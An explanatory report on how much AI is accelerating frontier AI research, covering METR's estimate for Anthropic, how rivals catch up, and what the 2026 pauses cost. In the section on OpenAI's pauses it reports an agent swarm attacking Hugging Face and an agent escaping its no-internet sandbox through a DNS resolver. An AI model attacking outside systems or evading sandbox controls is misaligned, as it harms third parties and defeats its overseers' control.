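On a question with a = 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one more unit of ability raises that to 73%. Going from three units above the difficulty to four raises the chance only from 95% to 98%. A gain of three percentage points near the top of a test can therefore represent as much improvement in ability as a gain of 23 points in the middle.

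Epoch AI estimates the models' abilities and the tests' difficulties together, which puts old and new tests on the same scale as long as some models have taken both. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Anthropic's version, the AECI, also draws on the company's internal benchmarks. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that the AECI contains more coding and agent tasks, while high scores on Epoch AI's index depend more on mathematics. Scores on the two indexes are not directly comparable.

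An analyst can measure the rate of progress by plotting each model's score against its date and fitting one straight line before a break point and another after it. The progress multiplier is the later slope divided by the earlier one. On METR's graph of Anthropic's models, the later line rises by about 29 points a year, 1.9 times as fast as before, so the earlier line rose by about 15 points a year. Progress therefore went from about 1.3 points a month to about 2.4.

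The estimated speedup can depend heavily on the position of the break in the trend. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it calculated a multiplier of 1.9 with the break at Opus 4.5, but 4.3 with the break at the next model, Opus 4.6. In the second case, the slope after the break depended almost entirely on Mythos.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published its assessment on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it mostly used to analyse the data.

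Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's finding that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the previous two years.

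The main index estimate is that AI capabilities have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Different assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, because they change how far apart the older and newer models are on the scale. METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

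The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, in which case 1.9 is too high, or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make comparing them misleading.

The index alone is therefore weak evidence for a doubling. METR also used other evidence, but the published report leaves out most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Anthropic said the confidential details it removed could help its competitors speed up. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Publishing everything might still not settle the matter, because METR and Anthropic's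 own researchers could interpret much of the redacted evidence in several ways.

Anthropic's public statements were less informative than its private ones. In August the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

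### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%, but that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Cotra notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking AI was now responsible. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report.

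In interviews with METR, Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third favoured an explanation that appears in the report only as "[redacted non-AI factor]", as dprkay (2026) notes in the LessWrong thread *dprkay's Shortform*.

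*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, AI Futures Project, 2026) converts METR's figures into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. In response, the group brought its forecasts of fully automated research forward to 2027. A result this unlikely under the model is good reason to revise it, but also to check the measurement, which outsiders can't do.

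### Progress on well-specified tasks

METR's estimate covers tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Progress on other work may be slower, because companies can train models directly on tasks whose answers are easy to check. The three measures on which Epoch AI found acceleration in the spring consist largely of programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on a fourth, WeirdML, where a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Developers had not focused their recent training on tasks like that. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

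*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares index-based forecasts with data on the work AI does inside companies. The comparison uses the length of task that AI completes successfully 80% of the time. Estimates extrapolated from the index are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

A constant ratio like that wouldn't affect the progress multiplier, because both measures would grow at the same rate. But Naam finds that the gap is widening. From June to October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete grew much more slowly than the extrapolations predicted. If the same is true at Anthropic, the company loses less progress in real research during a one-month pause than the index suggests.

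Better tests may not be available soon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update on METR's evaluations of public models, reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

### One jump or a faster trend

Some of the rise since October 2025 came from a single model, Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's index, Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months. In the spring, Todd thought this jump was most likely either a fluke or the result of an unusually large training run. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested it was about five times as large, and a company can't keep increasing the size of its models that fast. The next model Anthropic released, Opus 4.7, was only about one point above the old trend line, compared with almost six for Mythos.

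A developer would lose less progress by pausing after a single jump than by pausing during a faster trend. Suppose Anthropic's scores had kept rising by 15 points a year, apart from one jump of six points. They would have risen by 21 points over the year, which looks like progress at 1.4 times the old rate. But if the company then paused for a month, it would lose only a month of progress at the old rate, because the jump had already happened.

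The unreleased models are the best evidence against a single step at Mythos with no change in the rate before or after. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit that account. The unreleased models don't, and including the latest of them raises the estimated multiplier from about 1.7 to about 1.9. To put them on the same timeline as public models, METR dated each one by the day most Anthropic employees could start using it.

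There could still have been both a jump and a faster trend. dprkay redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, fits the data quite well. The ratio is 1.69 if the faster trend starts ten weeks after Anthropic's staff got an early version of Mythos, which allows time for the model to affect research. METR's finding about training compute may not rule this out, because it could mean only that compute has not been growing faster than before, which would leave room for a one-time increase. dprkay hypothesizes that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently, but the error bars are wide enough that the pattern could be noise.

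Another objection is that the trend did get faster, but AI may not have caused it. In a comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) after METR's report came out, the LessWrong writer nostalgebraist compares each developer's trend on the public index. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's pace did not change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have got the gains from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 acceleration, because they weren't good enough yet.

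This fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. It conflicts with METR's view of what was sustaining the pace a year later, but the evidence for that later view is redacted. The latest public result doesn't resolve this conflict. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index, above the level predicted by the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra. That could be because of AI assistance, or because Anthropic was already improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either company sped up.

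If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic would now lose about twice as much progress from a month's pause as it would have lost before late 2025, but there is no particular reason for that loss to keep growing. The argument that a pause of the same length loses steadily more progress over time holds only if AI is causing the acceleration.

### How fast researchers must be working

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast, because their work is only one of the inputs to progress. Cotra works backwards from METR's estimate to calculate how much more.

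Cotra starts by assuming that training compute keeps growing at its old rate, so better software has to account for the whole acceleration. Suppose software used to contribute two-thirds of the growth in effective compute, or two units out of three. If total growth doubles to six units and compute still contributes one, software has to contribute five, 2.5 times as much as before. If the two had contributed equally, software would have to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, partly because AI may not be responsible for all of the acceleration.

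Cotra then assumes that research labour and experiment compute have equal weight in a Cobb-Douglas function, and that experiment compute grows no faster than before. Research output therefore grows only with the square root of labour, so the labour speed-up must be the square of the software speed-up, or four to nine times.

The same arithmetic for METR's other figures shows how much the answer depends on the starting point.

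| Progress multiplier due to AI | Researcher speed-up needed if software contributed two-thirds of progress | If software contributed half |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 1.4 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 1.7 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 3 | 16 | 25 |

These are the speed-ups needed when the acceleration begins. Faster research also uses up the easy improvements faster, so Cotra estimates that the speed-up needed after several months of rapid progress is higher, perhaps about tenfold, though Cotra considers substantially higher or lower figures plausible.

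Tenfold here means researchers do everything ten times as fast, which Redwood Research calls serial labour acceleration. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much, no matter how many people it hired.

The result is close to the roughly twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in October. But that figure comes from informal emoji polls on Slack, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. In the spring, Greenblatt had estimated only about a 1.55-fold speed-up for Mythos. If both estimates are right, most of the increase happened in about half a year.

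Cotra's calculation also bears on whether a shortage of chips limits research. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 0.5, extra labour could at most double research output. If software is improving 2.5 times as fast because researchers are faster, labour must replace experiments more easily than an elasticity of 0.5 implies. With an elasticity of 0.67, researchers would have to work about 14 times as fast. But if the true acceleration due to AI is only 1.4, software needs to improve just 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, which is possible even with an elasticity of 0.5.

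### Why the speed-up must keep growing

Before AI helped much, hiring and new chips increased research effort just fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. When software improves faster, the difficulty of finding ideas also rises faster. Hiring can't speed up to match, so AI has to make up the difference.

Suppose software used to double every six months and r, the returns to research, is 1.5, meaning that three doublings of software take two doublings of research effort. At the old pace, effort had to double one and a third times a year. If software improves 2.5 times as fast, effort has to double three and a third times a year. Hiring and new chips still supply one and a third of those doublings, so AI has to supply the other two. Labour has half the weight in Cotra's model, so two doublings of effort take four doublings of labour.

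On these assumptions, the researcher speed-up has to double every three months to keep progress at twice its old rate. A company that starts with a speed-up of 6.3 needs one of about 12.5 three months later. If AI then stopped getting better at research and the speed-up stayed at 12.5, progress would gradually slow towards its old rate, and the progress lost in a month's pause would shrink towards its old level. If r were 3, the speed-up would have to double only every six months to keep progress at twice its old rate.

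If AI had caused all of it, a year of progress at the doubled rate would therefore be strong evidence that better models speed up research more. But AI probably didn't cause all of it, since METR thinks other factors were important at the start. According to Chan and Huamani, METR also concluded that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

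### What this means for a leader that pauses

If Anthropic had paused for a month in October 2026, it would have given up 1.9 months of progress at the old rate, based on METR's main index estimate. Other analysis choices give losses of 1.1 to 2.9 months. How much of its lead Anthropic would have lost depends on how quickly its rivals can make the same progress, and nobody has measured their pace as closely as Anthropic's.

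The pause would shorten Anthropic's lead by one month if a rival matched Anthropic's pace, but by 1.9 months if the rival still moved at the old rate. Using sparse public data, nostalgebraist finds that Anthropic is now improving faster than OpenAI. But public data leave out internal models, which noticeably changed the estimate for Anthropic.

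## Whether rivals catch up or fall further behind

Anthropic's pace of progress can't show whether its lead is growing, because its rivals may have sped up too. If developers all follow the same curve of progress, the leader's lead in time grows only if it has an advantage that followers will still lack when they reach its present capability.

### What could lengthen a lead

One such advantage is a model that nobody outside the company can use. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic had an unreleased model, Model 2, that it planned to keep for internal work. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a review of the company's August risk report, puts Model 2 only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's capability index, or about a month of progress. The difference was larger on a test in which models diagnose problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Model 2 found the cause of 62.8%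 of them, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model that scored 85% could fully substitute for its research staff.

A rival that depends on the leader's public products does its research with weaker tools than the leader, which can use its own models before release. But a rival that builds good models of its own can do the same. If two companies each use their best model internally for two months before releasing it, neither gains on the other.

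Revenue is another possible advantage, because the leader can spend it on chips. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If both trends continued for a year, Anthropic's spending would grow by a third relative to OpenAI's. Under Greenblatt's weight of 0.45 for experiment compute, a third more compute would make Anthropic's research about 14% faster relative to OpenAI's. That advantage would take a year to build, while a pause may last only weeks. A company that pauses its research can also keep selling its existing models and buying chips.

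The leader may also learn from its customers. *The Task Frontier Race* (2026), a theoretical paper on competition between AI companies, models this as a stock of data that loses a fixed fraction each period and grows in proportion to the work the company does for customers. A company with twice the business eventually has twice as much data. But the data give it a lasting technical advantage only if the data help its models do tasks they still fail. Otherwise, a larger market share brings in more money without improving the models.

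In that model, companies learn most from tasks where they can see a mistake and recover from it. Coding and research assistance are mostly like this, since an agent can run a test, read the error and try again. The leader's data are therefore especially useful for automating research. But followers also catch up fastest on these tasks, because they can make up for a weaker model with retries, search and better tools. The paper predicts that leaders will keep a larger advantage where errors are harmful or hard to reverse, as in driving or medical dosing. It has no data on whether the leader's data or the followers' workarounds matter more in AI research.

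### How rivals catch up

A rival can do its research with the leader's best public model, by buying access, or with open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's growth. They don't think this was true of DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that drew wide attention in January 2025. A rival now has capable research tools even if the leader refuses to sell to it.

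Followers can also train their models on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. This can transfer skills that the leader spent heavily to discover. *The Task Frontier Race* predicts that distillation will lower the cost of successful ways of working before it closes the gap in reliability.

Published research spreads the methods themselves, but frontier companies now guard these closely, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed. Companies sometimes publish results that reveal less about their methods. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later training teaches it to be useful. OpenAI had published its own record a month earlier. These records show rivals how fast each company has improved, but not which methods it used.

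Theft could close the gap much faster. Someone who copied the leader's model weights would immediately have its current capability, but would still need chips to run the model and methods to build the next one. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic hasn't moved its weight protection beyond the security level it calls ASL-3. The company plans ambitious research into defending itself against the best-resourced attackers by the time AI doubles its pace of progress. If a rival stole the weights during a pause, the leader would lose its lead and couldn't start rebuilding it until the pause ended.

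### How much computing power a follower needs

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Some of these models advanced the frontier, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that much of the recent improvement had come from better algorithms.

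About 29,000 of Nvidia's H100s, an older AI chip, could finish a run of that size in 100 days. This assumes that each runs at 40% of its top speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. At $2 an hour per chip, renting them would cost about $140 million, which many companies and governments could afford. That is less than 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

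But this is the price of repeating a run with known methods, and it leaves out the experiments that produced them. Anthropic believes its training is more efficient than other developers'. A follower without those methods would need more compute to get the same result. McCandlish acknowledged that disclosing the figures had a competitive downside, but thought the issue too important to keep them secret.

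The strongest models may also have taken more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, since Anthropic said only "most". In a LessWrong reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov supposes that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>, and that newer methods have cut the requirement to a third. If his guesses are right, a follower with those methods could match Fable 5 with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and one without them would need three times as many, which it could manage with more chips. At Chan and colleagues' rate of one doubling in training efficiency every four and a half months, a threefold gain takes about seven months.

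Anthropic's disclosure therefore makes the leader's advantage look less dependent on the size of its training runs and more on keeping its methods secret. If those methods leak during a pause, a follower with far fewer chips could catch up.

### When a pause slows the rivals too

The argument that automated research makes a pause more harmful to the leader usually assumes that rivals keep up their pace while the leader stops. If rivals use the leader's models in their own research, a pause may slow them down too.

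Suppose a rival does research at 1.8 times its old pace using the leader's public model, but would reach only 1.5 times using its own. Without a pause, better models from the leader would raise the rival's pace to 1.9 times in the second month and 2 times in the third, so in three months it would make 5.7 months of progress at its old pace. If the leader pauses development but keeps selling its current model, the rival makes 5.4 months of progress, only 5% less. If the leader also withdraws the model, the rival makes 4.5 months of progress, 21% less than without a pause, but the leader loses the revenue from the model.

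A short pause does little to slow a rival that uses the leader's model only as a research tool, but a longer pause slows it more because the rival misses more releases. A rival that also trains on the leader's outputs or copies its methods loses more when the leader pauses. For this reason, the AI Futures Project expects China to take longer to catch up with halted American companies than the present gap suggests.

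If the leader pauses, the rivals closest to it are likely to slow down least. They have strong models of their own, and other followers could switch to those models. A unilateral pause slows the whole field only if the leader is well ahead of everyone else.

### RAND's model of widening gaps

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, written for the US research organisation RAND, Sytsma asks when a temporary lead becomes permanent. He follows three gaps between a leading economic bloc and a follower. The technology gap x compares how good their AI is, the deployment gap z compares how widely they use it, and the hardware gap h compares their capacity to run it. Each gap is the logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's.

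When hardware is plentiful and the initial head start has ended, the first two gaps change each year by

change in x = λ<sub>x</sub>x + βz

change in z = ρx + λ<sub>z</sub>z

If λ<sub>x</sub> and λ<sub>z</sub> are negative, each gap tends to close by itself, for instance because the follower imitates the leader. The coefficient β describes how much wider use improves the technology, and ρ describes how much better technology widens use. With both λs negative, the gaps widen if

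βρ > λ<sub>x</sub>λ<sub>z</sub>

Suppose both gaps are 1 and both λs are −0.2, so each gap loses 0.2 a year to imitation and similar forces. If β and ρ are 0.3, each gap also gains 0.3 a year from the other, and both widen. If β and ρ are 0.1, both shrink. Sytsma calls the widening case a development flywheel, and it does not require recursive self-improvement.

If λ<sub>x</sub> is positive, the intelligence-explosion case, the gaps always widen while hardware is plentiful.

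Scarce hardware creates a third pathway. The follower can't deploy more AI than its hardware can run, while the leader spends its extra income on more hardware. Let μ be the rate at which an income gap adds to the hardware gap, and λ<sub>h</sub> the rate at which the hardware gap changes by itself. If investment responds quickly, the gaps widen when

βμ > λ<sub>x</sub>(λ<sub>h</sub> + μ)

In Sytsma's example of a stable gap, β is 0.2, μ is 0.05 and both λs are −0.15. These values make the left side 0.01 and the right side 0.015, so the gaps slowly close. Doubling β would make them widen.

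Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with different values. In about a fifth, the leader and follower converged. In roughly half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and 96% of those had a positive λ<sub>x</sub>. Sytsma reports that the median time to reach a hundredfold gap was about ten years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one.

These shares reflect the ranges Sytsma chose more than how likely each outcome is. The simulations drew λ<sub>x</sub> evenly from between −0.3 and 0.5, so it was positive from the start in about 63% of them. β and ρ ranged from 0 to 1 because nobody has measured them. With both λs at −0.2 and plentiful hardware, about 83% of random pairs of β and ρ from that range would widen the gaps.

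The upper limit for λ<sub>x</sub> is most relevant to the argument about pauses. Sytsma calculates it by assuming that only the leader automates AI research and that its software then improves four times as fast. Half of that software progress counts towards the technology gap, and a quarter of the speed-up remains after diffusion. Sytsma chose that quarter for simplicity, so the upper limit assumes that the leader keeps part of the gain, which is the premise in dispute.

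Another problem is that the model uses the calculated one-year increase in the gap, about 0.5, as a compound growth rate. A constant difference in speed would add the same amount to the logarithmic gap every year, so the gap would compound only if the leader's speed advantage also kept growing.

Sytsma also notes that if followers caught up faster when they were further behind, some gaps that grow without limit in the model would level off at a very large size. The model assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly and that nobody loses control of it. It measures income and leaves out alliances and third parties. It also treats each bloc as a single actor, so it can't show whether one American company will pull away from another.

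The model is still useful for thinking about how a pause affects a lead over time. Suppose a pause makes a gap 0.1 smaller than it would have been. If gaps grow at a continuous rate of 10% a year, that difference grows to about 0.16 after five years. If gaps shrink at 20% a year, it falls to about 0.04. A leader that expects gaps to widen therefore has more reason to worry about small early losses than one that expects rivals to catch up anyway.

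### Whether leaders or followers try harder

Sytsma's coefficients stay fixed regardless of what the two sides do. Economists who study technology races instead examine how much each competitor chooses to invest, and they disagree about whether the leader or the follower has more reason to invest.

Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that a challenger may invest more than the leader, because a new invention would partly replace profits the leader already earns. Suppose the leader earns 60, a challenger earns 10, and whoever makes the next breakthrough will earn 100. The leader would gain 40 from winning and the challenger 90. The leader also has 60 to lose if the challenger wins, but when a breakthrough is uncertain and would give the winner the whole market, the challenger's larger gain can still lead it to invest more.

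Josh Lerner found a similar pattern in a 1997 study of disk drive makers. Firms behind the leader tended to innovate more. The makers competed to store more data on each disk, and the one with the densest drive could take customers from the others. The comparison is reasonable because AI developers also compete through frequent releases of better products, but disk drives, unlike AI systems, couldn't help design their successors.

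In other models the leader pulls away. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Christopher Harris and John Vickers, 1987) models a race with many stages in which the leader tries harder than the follower, and both try harder when the race is close. A competitor far behind has little chance of winning, so it has less reason to spend money trying.

In Harris and Vickers' race model, a pause that narrowed the gap would encourage the follower to invest more, so the leader would lose ground faster than the follower's earlier pace suggested. In Reinganum's model, the follower has a strong incentive to invest before the pause begins. In either case, the follower can act on that incentive only if it can get the chips and staff.

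### How far apart the developers are

Open-weight models provide the best public record of whether followers are keeping up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each major model's score on the day its developer published the weights and looks back to when a public proprietary model first reached that score.

| Open-weight model | Release | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
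| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Summer 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

The lag has not grown steadily. It depends on when it is measured, because the best open-weight model falls another day behind every day until a better one comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release and 93 days behind by 3 December.

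Dborin (2026) chose the date in the title of *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* by extending a trend from one index, on which the gap between open-source models and the frontier had been shrinking since 2024. Dborin doubted the forecast in the same article, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months. The gap didn't reach zero, at least on the index Raschka used. Cloutier and colleagues write that every benchmark is a product of its era, which is a reason to distrust any single set of tests over several years.

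Because the frontier has sped up, a follower whose lag holds steady must have sped up too. If open-weight developers were four months behind in October 2025 and then continued at the old rate while the frontier moved 1.9 times as fast, they would have been more than eight months behind by November 2026. With METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers, they would still have been about six and a half months behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind, so on this index at least one follower has sped up. It may have done so through its own research or by copying, and only a follower that relied on copying would slow down much if the leader paused.

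The evidence from cybersecurity is less favourable to followers. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, with earlier closed models. A lag of 6-7 months would be consistent with followers having hardly sped up, but it could also have existed before the frontier accelerated. If open-weight developers tune their models to popular benchmarks, general indexes will understate the practical gap.

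The leading companies' models are closer to one another in capability than most open-weight models are to them. In an October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart reported that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released about seven weeks earlier, and was closer to the frontier than any Gemini model since February. Anthropic has since moved ahead with Fable 5.2.

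These rankings leave out unreleased models, so Anthropic's real lead could be larger or smaller. But if Anthropic and OpenAI were also tied in October counting unreleased models, Anthropic had no calendar lead over OpenAI, and even a short pause would have put it behind, whether or not AI had sped up its research.

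## What the pauses of 2026 cost in research progress

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026, and at the end of November Anthropic announced that it had put off its next large training run. Neither company stopped all its research, so multiplying the length of a pause by the pace of progress gives only a rough upper limit on the progress lost.

### OpenAI's first pause

On 20 July OpenAI discovered that a swarm of its agents was attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and shut the attack down. It then stopped running frontier models on its research clusters for any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It reviewed these jobs one by one, restarted some under new controls, and held back those that needed more changes. The slowdown included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment, according to OpenAI's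 *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

By 18 August, when OpenAI announced all this, the two weeks were over, but its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Many jobs involving Astra, an upcoming model that OpenAI thought might have reached its "critical" threshold for cyberattack ability, were also on hold. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. The company said that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figures for either.

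OpenAI's researchers still ran a record number of experiments per person in August, so research clearly hadn't stopped. With the extra computing power they had by then, they might have run even more without the restrictions.

### OpenAI's second pause

On 20 September an OpenAI agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, the service that looks up a website's numerical address. Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for recursive self-improvement, said the company would not run its most capable models at all until it had made its systems more secure (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*).

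OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of these models on 1 October, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The pause lasted 11 days, three fewer than the first, but it covered more. OpenAI's researchers could not use their strongest models, though ChatGPT and the service for outside developers kept running.

That could slow even the research that continued. Suppose OpenAI was progressing at twice the old rate with its best models and would progress at 1.7 times the old rate without them. Over eleven days without them, it would lose a little over three days of progress at the old rate, plus whatever the stopped training would have achieved.

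OpenAI also abandoned the training run in which the agent had escaped. The Beijing newspaper report *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026) describes the company's plan to start a new one with more alignment work.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

Anthropic has postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), supports slowing AI development but considers halting it infeasible and undesirable. The essay also announces a 14-day waiting period before new models can help build their successors.

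Anthropic delayed its next AI model by six weeks to allow time to improve the security of its model weights and the alignment of the model, and Amodei says that no incident prompted the decision (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

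The delay applies only to pretraining, not to Anthropic's other research (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January*, 2026). But Anthropic has also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to safety projects (Rojas, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, 2026).

### The losses in old-rate months

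The table converts each pause into months of progress at the old rate, assuming all research stopped. A multiplier of 1 means AI has not sped up progress. The other three multipliers come from METR's work at Anthropic: 1.4 is its index estimate with every developer's models included, 2 is roughly its central estimate, and 3 would not have surprised METR.

| Pause | Length | Multiplier 1 | Multiplier 1.4 | Multiplier 2 | Multiplier 3 |
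|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, reinforcement learning on its latest models | 2 weeks | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| OpenAI, its most capable models | 11 days | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Anthropic, pretraining of its next model | at least 6 weeks | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 4.1 |

If AI doubles the rate of research progress, Anthropic would lose about twelve weeks of progress at the old rate, or 2.8 months, during its six-week delay. It would lose almost another half month for each week it adds.

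These figures are upper bounds on what the companies lost during the pauses, because other research went on. If half of a company's progress came from work that continued at full speed, the loss would be half the figure in the table.

Applying METR's figures to OpenAI is an assumption, because METR measured the pace at Anthropic. The public data suggest that OpenAI is now improving more slowly, so the column for 1.4 may be more accurate for OpenAI than the column for 2.

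METR's estimate for Anthropic is also an average over a year in which the company had already slowed some of its work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a freeze of about a month in April on all changes to its reinforcement learning environments. Some researchers also moved temporarily from pretraining and reinforcement learning to security. If these measures had slowed progress as much as stopping all work for a month, progress in the other eleven months would have run at about 2.1 times the old rate instead of 1.9. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty in METR's estimate.

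Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The pause and the lead are both in calendar time, so neither needs to be adjusted for the speed of research. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival on the same curve, a complete stop of six weeks would use up nearly half its lead at any speed of research. The 2.8 months in the table is measured in months of research at the old rate, so it should be compared with a lead measured the same way. At twice the old rate, a three-month lead is worth about six old-rate months.

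### Why Anthropic may lose much less

Anthropic can keep improving its methods while it waits. At Chan and colleagues' rate of one doubling in training efficiency every four and a half months, six weeks of research would give the January run about 24% more effective compute from the same chips. The model would arrive six weeks late but be somewhat better than the one Anthropic had planned to train in November. Meanwhile, Anthropic could use the chips reserved for the run to do experiments or serve customers.

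Moving 100 people reduces this benefit. If they made up a tenth of the staff working on better methods, their absence would slow that work by about 6%, given Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 for research labour. Over six weeks, the company would lose two to three days of that work.

Anthropic also has to wait six weeks longer for a stronger model to use in its research. The argument about rising losses depends on this part of the loss, because it grows with how much each new model speeds up the next. If the new model would have raised the pace from 2 to 2.2 times the old rate, Anthropic would lose about 0.3 months of progress at the old rate by getting it six weeks late, a tenth of the figure in the table.

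### Costs that outlast a pause

Some of OpenAI's delay falls outside the dates in the table. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August, 29 days after the company discovered the attack. If all its research had been on hold that long, the loss at a multiplier of 2 would have been 1.9 old-rate months instead of 0.9.

OpenAI also lost the progress it had made in the run it abandoned in September. If that run had been going for three weeks, OpenAI would have needed another three weeks, on top of the 11 days, to get the new run to the same point, so that one model would have been delayed by 32 days.

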